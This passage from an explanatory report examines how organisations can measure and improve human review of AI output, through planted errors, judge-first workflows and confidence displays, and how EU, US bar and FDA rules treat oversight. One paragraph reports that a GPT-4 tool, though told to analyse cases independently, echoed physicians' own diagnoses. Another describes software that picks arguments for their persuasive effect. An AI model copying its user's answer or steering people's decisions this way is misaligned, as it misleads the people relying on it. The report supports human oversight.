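- Staff know that the organisation plants errors, but not when.
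- Emergency departments and other urgent services plant none, because time spent on an invented patient delays a real one.

Planting errors can make reviewers look better than they are. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, as volunteers did when searching for tools in cluttered images, so the extra errors may make reviewers more alert. Planting one error per 100 outputs raises the share of wrong outputs from 2% to about 3%, which few reviewers would notice. Planting one in every ten would raise it to more than 10%, and the work would no longer resemble the reviewers' normal job.

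The result also depends on which errors the organisation plants. A law firm that plants only invented cases won't find out whether its lawyers notice a false description of a real one. It could reuse errors that an earlier audit uncovered, but reviewers have already missed those, so they are harder to catch than average and would make the catch rate look too low. Planted errors are therefore less suited to estimating the true catch rate than to tracking changes in vigilance, which requires keeping their difficulty about the same.

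### Recording the first judgement

An audit can show that a doctor approved a wrong diagnosis, but not whether the AI misled the doctor or both made the same mistake independently. To find out, the organisation can ask staff to record their own answer before they see the AI's, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews. Doing this for a random 5% of cases would take much less time than doing it for all of them. These answers would also show how well staff perform without AI.

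Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, collected such records in the trial of 70 US physicians whose assisted scores came close to the AI's own. They assigned 43 of the physicians to work through written cases with ordinary reference sources before consulting the AI. These physicians recorded their answers, pasted them with the case into a customised version of GPT-4, read its analysis, and then revised or kept their answers.

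The final diagnosis and the proposed next steps were worth up to four points per case. After the physicians read the AI's analysis, this score rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The published changes total 102 points gained and 13 lost.

The AI's advice therefore seems to have done far more good than harm. But these figures don't give a catch rate, because the researchers planted no errors. Some of the gain may also have come from thinking about each case twice, since no group took a second look without AI.

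Even in short sessions with a facilitator present, 6 of the 43 physicians didn't always follow the procedure. Some pasted in only the case, without their own answers. A hospital that wants reliable records would need software that hides the AI's answer until the doctor has entered their own.

### Ways to change how people rely on AI

If the measurements show that people accept too many wrong outputs, the organisation can change how they work with the tool.

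| Intervention | What the user experiences | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement first | Records an answer before seeing the AI's | Time on every case |
| Cognitive forcing | Has to pause or think before getting or accepting advice | Time and irritation |
| Adaptive analysis | Sees arguments that software has selected for or against the advice | Past cases with known answers |
| Displayed confidence | Sees how likely the AI thinks it is to be right | Testing whether the figures are accurate |
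| Automatic source checks | Sees flags on claims that software can't match to a source | Time spent on false flags |
| Periods without AI | Works unaided on some days or cases | Loss of the AI's help |

Any of these can reduce overreliance just by making people accept fewer outputs, right or wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers accept 80% of the wrong ones and 98% of the right ones. The organisation then urges them to be more sceptical, and both rates fall by 10 percentage points. Reviewers now accept 5 fewer wrong outputs and reject 95 more right ones. Each extra rejection of a right output wastes time at best, and at worst the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. General warnings and appeals for caution are the most likely to have this effect, because they don't help anyone tell right outputs from wrong ones.

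Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's may protect them from wrong advice, but it can also make them less likely to correct their own mistakes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, although overall scores hardly differed. One explanation is that physicians who had already committed to an answer were less willing to take good advice, a form of underreliance.

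The AI may also have given worse advice because it had read the physicians' answers. The researchers had told it to analyse each case independently. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the physician answered first, compared with 3% where the AI did. Hiding the physician's answer from the AI until it has given its own should prevent this copying, but the trial didn't test that.

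Answering first took slightly longer, 688 seconds per case versus 631, though chance could explain the difference. When the researchers excluded physicians who hadn't followed the procedure, the gap widened to 92 seconds and was statistically significant, but they hadn't planned that comparison.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts the habit of accepting advice without thinking. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this design with members of the public, along with two others that made participants wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. If a hospital imposes an unpopular delay on every output, staff may learn to click through it. A fixed delay also applies equally to right and wrong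 outputs, so an organisation that uses one should check whether underreliance rises.

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this trade-off by varying what people saw from case to case. Participants predicted either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. They had advice from an AI that was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short comment on how each fact about the person might affect the prediction. Showing participants all the comments, or one at a time in random order, had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

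The researchers then built software to choose the comments. It estimated what the participant would have answered alone and combined this with the AI's advice to get a target answer. It then showed the comments that seemed most likely to move the participant towards the target, and stopped when more comments would not help. The first comment shown supported the AI's income prediction in 59% of cases where the prediction was right and 25% of cases where it was wrong.

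In an experiment with 844 people across the two tasks, this selection significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's advice alone, and didn't significantly change underreliance. This is the best evidence here that an intervention can reduce overreliance without making people reject more good advice. But accuracy improved significantly over advice alone only on the income task.

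The method would be hard to use in professional work. The software needs past cases with known answers, which an intelligence analyst may never have. It also has to estimate when the AI is wrong, and if that estimate is good, the organisation could just show people the target answer. Choosing arguments for their persuasive effect is also a form of manipulation. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same technique to push people toward harmful decisions.

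Displaying the AI's confidence is much simpler and could help reviewers decide what to check. Suppose a model labels 100 of 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and these contain 12 of its 20 errors. The uncertain outputs are wrong 12% of the time, and the others about 0.9% of the time. Reviewers who concentrate on the uncertain outputs will be checking where errors are most common, but they may be quicker to accept the 8 errors that aren't labelled. If the displayed confidence is too low for correct answers, it will encourage underreliance instead, as it did in the betting game. The organisation therefore has to test the confidence figures on its own cases, and again after each update.

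Automatic source checks can catch errors without making people more suspicious of everything. A program that looks up every citation in a brief flags an invented case that a tired lawyer might miss. But reviewers may treat a clean result as approval of the whole document, including descriptions of real cases that the program may not have checked.

Periods without AI are meant to preserve skill. While the AI is off, reviewers avoid its bad advice but also lose its good advice, so any benefit has to come later, from reviewers being better at recognising its mistakes. The Polish colonoscopy study didn't test whether regular unaided work would have protected the doctors' skills.

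In the Swedish mammography trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading. A programme with the same results that turned AI off for 5% of women would find about 7 fewer cancers per 100,000 screened. Radiologists could avoid this loss by practising on old cases with known outcomes, though this would take up working time.

### The EU's AI Act

Lawmakers could require organisations to measure how well their reviewers perform. So far, they have mostly required that a competent person be present.

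The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and AI in some medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the law calls automation bias.

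These duties don't yet apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set them to start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

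The European Commission's *Article 26* will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They will also have to monitor each system and keep its logs for at least six months. Those logs could supply much of the material for an audit, but neither article requires anyone to calculate a catch rate.

A regulator could argue that an organisation can't show "effective" oversight without such evidence. But the text sets no test for effectiveness, and a reviewer's awareness of automation bias is hard to verify. Awareness may also offer limited protection, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on developers and neglects other causes of the bias, including the context in which people use the system.

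The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a photograph. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The two people check independently of each other, but the system may still influence them both, because both may know which match it proposed.

Some companies are preparing to show even less than the law requires. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that when teams have to document human oversight, they often point to an organisational chart. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement doesn't stop a system from counting as high-risk, so adding a reviewer won't exempt a company from the rules.

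### Rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, its main ethics opinion on generative AI, in July 2024. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could violate the duty of competence, according to the law firm Joseph Hollander.

The opinion allows lawyers to verify less when they use a tool designed for legal work, particularly if their experience with the tool gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it. An article in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong and notes that Mississippi's bar has adopted it word for word. In principle, calibrated reliance requires checking a reliable tool less, but experience is often a poor measure of reliability, especially for lawyers who check few citations or whose tool has just been updated.

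The opinion would be safer if it required an audit as part of a "reasonable basis." A firm could check a random sample of the tool's citations against the cited decisions, and repeat the check after every major update. Lawyers could then rely on the firm's figures instead of an impression of the tool's accuracy.

Courts have focused on individual filings. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The court in *Hill v. Workday* expects supervising lawyers to read the pleadings and check the citations. These rules require specific checks, but a court usually learns whether they were done only after someone finds an error.

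A judge may give a firm credit for its safeguards without evidence that they work. Because the firm in the Delaware fee dispute had an AI policy and had trained its staff, the court decided not to sanction it. Neither the policy nor the training shows how many false citations the firm's reviewers catch. If courts also gave credit for audit results, firms would have a reason to collect them.

### US guidance on clinical software

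In the United States, a 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions. One is that the developer intends health professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version is dated 29 January 2026, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consulting firm Innolitics. It replaced a 6 January version, which had replaced the 2022 guidance, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

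In its guidance, the FDA warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to rely too much on software, especially when time is short, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The agency will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when deciding whether clinicians can review a recommendation independently, an article in the National Law Review reports. It also recommends that developers describe their data, clinical validation results and any known limitations in plain language, according to CITI Program, a training provider.

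This information can help a doctor judge a recommendation, but it doesn't show how often doctors catch the software's mistakes. The exemption depends on what the developer intends to make possible for doctors. In the experiments with planted errors, though, doctors could look for other evidence and often followed the wrong advice anyway.

The exemption may also favour the kind of software that is hardest to review. Software that analyses medical images remains a device and can't qualify. A program that recommends a diagnosis from written notes may qualify, although a written diagnosis is usually harder to check than a mark on an image. Lawmakers may have had other reasons to treat images differently, but ease of human review would be a reason to exempt the image software instead.

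### Choosing what to review

When no rule specifies which outputs to review, organisations have to decide for themselves. Reviewing everything makes sense when there are few outputs, errors could do serious harm, and a reviewer can spot them quickly. For example, a clinic that sends 30 letters a day can have someone confirm that each one names the right patient. If an audit shows that reviewers cause more harm than they prevent, the clinic should limit them to obvious and serious errors, or end the review.

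When there are more outputs, reviewing by risk saves time, as long as the organisation can identify the risky ones. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 AI-drafted letters a week and reviews only the 200 that mention a new diagnosis or a change of medicine. It still has to audit some of the other 800 to check whether they are as safe as it believes. If a random 100 of them contain no errors, that is reassuring, but there could still be as many as 22 errors among the 800.

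Some errors call for a check that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. These include errors so rare that people stop looking for them and errors that a reader can't see. When an AI model reorganises a ledger, a program can compare every entry with the original. A pharmacy system can refuse any dose above a fixed limit, however busy the pharmacist is.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of the errors, so 14 get through. The organisation then adds a checking program. Half of the errors are of a kind it can detect, and it catches 90% of those, which removes 9. If reviewers still catch 30% of the remaining 11, about 8 get through. If they relax because of the program and catch only 10%, about 10 get through, still fewer than the 14 without it.

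Such programs cannot catch many errors of judgement. To find these, a second professional can decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's. This is expensive, so it is best kept for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### When measurement becomes surveillance

Measuring how well professionals review AI output means recording their decisions and sometimes planting errors for them to catch. Staff may reasonably fear that their employer will use the results to discipline or dismiss them. That fear could also make their work worse, since a reviewer worried about missing a planted error may start changing anything that looks slightly doubtful.

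An organisation can measure its review process without scoring individuals. The 500 audited outputs contained about ten errors. If 20 reviewers had shared the work, each would have faced about half an error on average, so a ranking would mostly reflect luck. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 50% of errors from one who catches 70% would take about 93 errors each, or 4,650 audited outputs per person at an error rate of 2%. The organisation can therefore remove names before anyone analyses the results and lose little useful information. If it plants errors, it can show each reviewer their own results and give managers only the total.

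Measurement can also protect staff from unfair blame. A doctor who signed a harmful letter could point to audit results showing that most colleagues miss the same kind of error.

This reply depends on employers keeping their promises. AI tools often log who approved what, and in a team of three, removing names hides very little. After Penda Health told clinicians how they ranked against their peers, the clinicians left fewer alerts unresolved, so managers elsewhere may be tempted to do the same. The EU's AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but that duty doesn't cover what the employer does with records of people's reviews. Staff would need a separate agreement on who can see the results and whether the employer may use them in disciplinary cases.
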